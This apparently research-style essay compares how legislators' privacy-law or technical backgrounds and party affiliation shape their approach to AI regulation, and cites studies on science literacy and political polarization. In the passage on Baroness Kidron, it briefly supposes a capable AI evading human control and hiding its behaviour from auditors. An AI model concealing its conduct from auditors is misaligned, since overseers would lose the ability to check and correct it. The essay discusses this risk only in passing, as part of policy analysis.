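Legislators who had already written a privacy law could build on it when they turned to AI. Privacy laws distinguish the company that decides how to use personal data from any company that handles the data for it. They also require an assessment before risky uses and give people rights over decisions based on their data. Several of the first broad AI bills in American states adapted these ideas.

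| In privacy law | In the AI bills |
|---|---|
| Separate duties for the company that controls the data and the one that processes it | Separate duties for the organisation that uses an AI system (the deployer) and the one that builds it (the developer) |
| Assessment before risky uses of data | Impact assessment for AI used in important decisions |
| Rights to correct data and opt out of profiling | Rights to an explanation, to correct data and to appeal |
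| Enforcement by the state attorney general, often with time to fix a violation | The same |

Maroney's earlier AI bill, SB 2, was explicitly linked to his privacy law. It would have required some deployers to tell people about their existing right to opt out of profiling in fully automated decisions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Setting the Stage*. The bill's main purpose was to prevent discrimination in areas such as jobs, health care and housing. The state Senate passed versions of it two years in a row, but the House didn't take them up because the Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, threatened a veto, Pluribus News reports. Maroney then moved some of the housing protections into a 2025 update of the privacy law.

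In Colorado, the Democrat Robert Rodriguez co-sponsored the state's 2021 privacy act and its 2024 AI act. The AI act required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers would also have to assess a system's impact, tell people when it contributed to an important decision, and let them correct mistakes and appeal. Legislators postponed the act before it could take effect.

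Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas Republican, wrote his state's 2023 privacy law and introduced a similarly structured AI bill in late 2024. The version that passed in 2025 dropped the impact assessments and most other duties on private companies. It bans building or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, so an unequal result alone doesn't prove a violation.

A shared background therefore led a Republican and two Democrats to similar first drafts. Party may help explain why Texas narrowed its bill the most, but Maroney also had to narrow his, even though Democrats controlled his state's legislature and governorship. The three drafts aren't independent evidence, because Maroney led a bipartisan working group, which included Capriglione, where state legislators compared ideas on AI.

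### Does this path lead away from catastrophic risk?

A privacy law protects identifiable people from organisations that use their data. Someone rejected by a hiring program can ask for an explanation or complain to the attorney general. These rights are useless against a model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen, because the victims have no relationship with the company. Deployers are also poorly placed to control that danger, because it may arise before the developer has any customers.

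Maroney's emphasis fits this explanation. In March 2026 he argued for action because "real harms are happening to Connecticut residents right now", according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *General Law Committee Advances Bills to Strengthen Consumer Privacy and Online Safety* (2026). Someone who thinks this way may see extinction as a distraction, or may think a state senator can do more about chatbots and hiring software.

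But the law that finally passed in Connecticut also covers frontier AI, so a legislator who starts with discrimination can add frontier safety later. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* describes a 39-section package that covers companion chatbots, hiring tools, social media, layoffs and protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers. According to the law firm Freshfields, the whistleblower rules apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as California's SB 53. The hiring rules still resemble Rodriguez's Colorado act, but they cover only employment and require developers to tell deployers much less.

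Trahan made a similar move in Congress. Years before the Frontier Act, she sponsored a bill to let people delete their information from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal data. Privacy specialists noticed that her AI bill with Obernolte had moved far from their usual concerns. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, written for an association of privacy professionals, described the House draft as focused on catastrophic risk "with a few other ideas sprinkled in". Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised the revised bill for this narrow focus, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that investigates corporate influence on government.

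Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat in the European Parliament, has a record closer to Capriglione's. He negotiated the EU's General Data Protection Regulation for the centre-right European People's Party, then led the Parliament's 2022 report on AI, which warned that Europe was falling behind in the global race. He has since called for changes to the data-protection law to help innovation, while supporting rules that would make companies liable for harm from AI. His case shows that experience with regulation can make a politician more aware of its drawbacks.

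In Britain, two politicians with opposite approaches to data protection have both signed ControlAI's statement on superintelligence. Baroness Kidron, a peer who belongs to no party, campaigned for the children's data-protection code that Parliament required in 2018. Sir John Whittingdale, a Conservative MP and former data minister, took a bill through the Commons in 2023 that would have loosened some data-protection rules. Their signatures weaken the idea that data-protection work leads only to concern about misuse. But ControlAI recruits its supporters, so it may have persuaded both regardless of their earlier work.

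Kidron's explanation of the danger still reflects her background. In a January 2026 speech in the Lords, she said that "AI will not evade human control because it suddenly becomes clever". She argued that it would do so because people had designed systems in which nobody was responsible, could see clearly or could intervene in time. According to Parallel Parliament, she wanted audits carried out in Britain, more power for the AI Security Institute and less dependence on American suppliers. She would address loss of control with familiar tools such as audits, but these would be of limited use if a capable model hid its behaviour from the auditors.

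### Party and background together

The grid brings these cases together and adds several politicians with neither background for comparison.

| | Technical training | Data-protection work | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and centre-left | Foster, Lieu, Beyer, Bores: warn of catastrophe | Maroney, Rodriguez: mostly discrimination and consumer harm | Sanders, Casar: want to ban superintelligence |
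| Right and centre-right | Obernolte: dismissive in 2023, frontier bill in 2026 | Capriglione (who also has a physics degree), Voss: mostly misuse and the costs of regulation. Whittingdale: signed ControlAI's statement | Moran: wants a kill switch. Johnson: says extinction fears are overstated |
| No party | | Kidron: sees loss of control as a failure of accountability | |

The Democrats with technical training talk more about catastrophe than those who came from privacy law, a difference that party can't explain. But three of the four technically trained Democrats are in Congress, while Maroney and Rodriguez are state legislators who began writing their AI bills before frontier safety laws were common. Sanders and Casar, who have neither background, also want the strictest measures.

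The evidence on conservatives is even harder to interpret. Only two in the grid have technical training, and one of them, Capriglione, also came to AI through privacy law, so we can't separate the effects of his two backgrounds. It's unclear whether Obernolte's early doubts came from his party, his experience of writing software or his personality. Legislators also choose their careers and specialisms. Someone who already worries about companies misusing data is more likely to write a privacy law, so the work may reflect an existing concern rather than cause it.

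The grid also includes only people who have attracted attention. Suppose 20 legislators have technical training and half of them are worried about catastrophe. If 80% of the worried ones speak publicly and 20% of the others do, a journalist will find ten with a stated view, eight of whom are worried. Training will appear to strongly predict concern, even though the full group is evenly split.

### Could more knowledge make the party gap wider?

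Research on climate change gives another reason to doubt that technical knowledge would bring the parties together. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. Participants also answered 22 questions that tested their knowledge of basic science and their ability to reason with numbers.

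The Cultural Cognition Project's *Do people with higher levels of “science aptitude” see more risk* reports that less concerned people averaged 12.6 correct answers and more concerned people averaged 12.3, a trivial difference. If public disagreement came from ignorance, the more concerned people should have scored higher.

The two groups that the nanotechnology experiment had also pushed apart showed opposite patterns that were not visible in the average. Higher scorers were a little more worried among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and a little less worried among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The gap between the groups was therefore widest among the people who knew most, as it was on nuclear power.

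The widening was fairly small compared with the existing gap. The groups' average ratings were 7.4 and 3.15, a gap of about 4.3 points. If ratings within each group typically vary by about 3 points and test scores vary equally in both, we can estimate how much wider the gap is among people one standard deviation above the average score than among those one below it:

extra gap = 2 × (0.08 + 0.12) × 3 = 1.2 points

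Kahan and colleagues suggest that people use their reasoning skills to defend their own group's views. An ordinary person's opinion on climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but they could lose friends or face difficulties at work because of it. Agreeing with the people around them is therefore in their personal interest, even if it makes good collective decisions harder.

Legislators have a stronger reason than most voters to get the facts right, because their opinions can affect the law. But they also have more to lose by contradicting their party, such as a primary or a committee post. The table of 21 members of Congress closely resembles Kahan's results, with no overall difference by training but a wider party gap among trained members. It includes only two trained Republicans, so the resemblance could easily be a coincidence.

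Knowledge doesn't widen the gap on every subject. *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs* (Drummond and Fischhoff, 2017) used a national survey of Americans' views on six scientific topics. Liberals and conservatives generally differed more on stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change the more education or scientific knowledge they had. The researchers found no such widening on nanotechnology and genetically modified food, which had not become part of wider political conflict.

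People with better scientific knowledge were also more likely to accept the scientific evidence on nanotechnology, evolution and the Big Bang. So knowledge can move people towards the evidence even when it also helps them defend their side. Drummond and Fischhoff's second explanation for the widening is that educated people may be overconfident and therefore hold more extreme views. Their survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show whether education caused either pattern.

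Until recently, AI risk looked more like nanotechnology than climate change, because neither party had a clear position on it. President Trump's "hoax" posts have made it more like climate change. A Republican who learned about neural networks in 2023 could become worried without breaking with the party, but one who learns about them now may use that knowledge to find weaknesses in the warnings.

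The comparison with climate change is limited because climate scientists broadly agree on the main facts, while AI experts disagree widely about the chance of human extinction. Two legislators could understand the technology well, reason honestly and still reach different conclusions, so disagreement among trained legislators doesn't prove that they are just defending their parties.

### How to separate the effects

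A better survey would ask legislators about their training as well as their party, and ask all of them the same question about catastrophic risk. Researchers could then estimate:

concern = a + b × Republican + c × trained + d × (Republican × trained)

The variables "Republican" and "trained" are 1 for yes and 0 for no. The difference training makes is *c* among Democrats and *c* + *d* among Republicans. If training makes members of both parties more worried, *c* and *c* + *d* will both be positive. Kahan's pattern would produce a positive *c* and a negative *c* + *d*.

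It would be hard to survey enough legislators with technical training. If 1,000 legislators replied, half from each party, and 8% had technical training, the sample would include only 40 trained members from each party. The margin of error on the difference in the party gap between trained and untrained members would be about 23 points, so the survey would fail to detect a real difference of 20 points more often than not. Researchers would need to contact every technically trained legislator they could find, including those who have never mentioned AI.

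Even a large survey couldn't show that technical training changes legislators' positions, because people choose what to study. Researchers could instead look at safe seats where a technically trained candidate faced an untrained one in a close party primary, and compare the seats the trained candidate won with those the trained candidate lost. The districts should be similar on average, and the party is the same, so later differences in bills and votes would more likely come from the legislators themselves. There may be too few such primaries for a firm answer, and trained candidates may also differ from their rivals in age, wealth or outlook.

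An experiment could give results sooner. A university could offer legislators from both parties a short technical course on AI and use a lottery to choose who attends first. Six months later, researchers would confidentially survey all applicants about catastrophic risk and possible remedies, and check which bills they had sponsored. ControlAI's briefings can't provide this evidence because no randomly chosen group had to wait for them. But a few days of teaching is much less than Foster's career in physics, so a course that changed nobody's mind wouldn't prove that deeper training has no effect.
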